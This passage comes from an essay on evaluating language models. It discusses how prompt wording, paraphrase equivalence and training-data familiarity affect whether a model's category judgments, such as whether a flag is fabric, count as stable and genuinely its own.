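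The objection matters in practice. Messing had written a fifth prompt for MMLU but left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so the program cut off many of the replies. He excluded the prompt because it didn't ask for the same kind of answer as the other four. If he had kept it and counted the cut-off replies as wrong, the share of variation due to prompts would have risen from 2.7% to 70%.

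*AfriSyCo* reports a similar change. When the researchers paraphrased a prompt in Twi, a language of Ghana, Qwen3-8B chose the answer they were tracking in 4.2% of cases, down from 70.8%. They concluded that the new wording may have measured something else.

Romanou and colleagues count two wordings as equivalent if the right answer stays the same and no necessary information is lost. A language model checked samples of every alteration, and three experts also checked the riskiest ones. Together they found that 99.8% of cases kept all the crucial information. This test works for exam questions, but questions about flags have no agreed answer. For those, a researcher can have people judge whether the question is the same in both frames, without showing them the model's replies. She can also ask people to answer the question in each frame. If their answers change in the same way as the model's,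 the cause is probably the English language and not a defect in the model.

She has to make these decisions before she sees the results. Otherwise she could make any model look consistent by treating each frame that disagrees as a different question. Separating the meanings is also better than discarding frames. If the flag scores about 0.9 whenever the question is about cloth and about 0.2 whenever it is about a design, the model has two consistent classifications, and the average of 0.5 describes neither.

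### When stability comes from the training text

A model can give stable answers without having the category. If most texts about flags call them pieces of fabric, the model may answer every paraphrase of a question with the same few phrases. Other models will often agree, because their developers trained them on much of the same text.

Familiar tests are especially suspect. Lin cites a study in which GPT-3.5 answered a Big Five questionnaire under thousands of prompt variations, and its answers varied less than people's did. The questionnaire is widely available online, and Lin suggests that the familiar items may have activated stable associations between words. In other studies, this consistency could disappear when the prompts no longer resembled the usual ones.

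Exposure to a test's source material can also raise scores. After Cao and colleagues trained a medium-sized GPT-2 on extra sentences, it scored 22% when none of them came from the passages the test was based on and 33% when all of them did. A study should test whether a model can use what it learned when the familiar phrases are missing.

A category must stay stable across wordings with the same meaning to count as the model's own, but stability isn't sufficient. Invented items such as tarvels help, because a model can't have memorised answers about them. Testing other behaviour helps too. A model that calls a tarvel concrete however the question is framed, but can't work out that it would get wet in the rain, has probably learned little more than how to use the word "concrete". If it gets both right, it has at least combined a new definition with what it knows about physical things. With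 an open model, researchers can then alter its activations to test whether both answers depend on the same internal feature.
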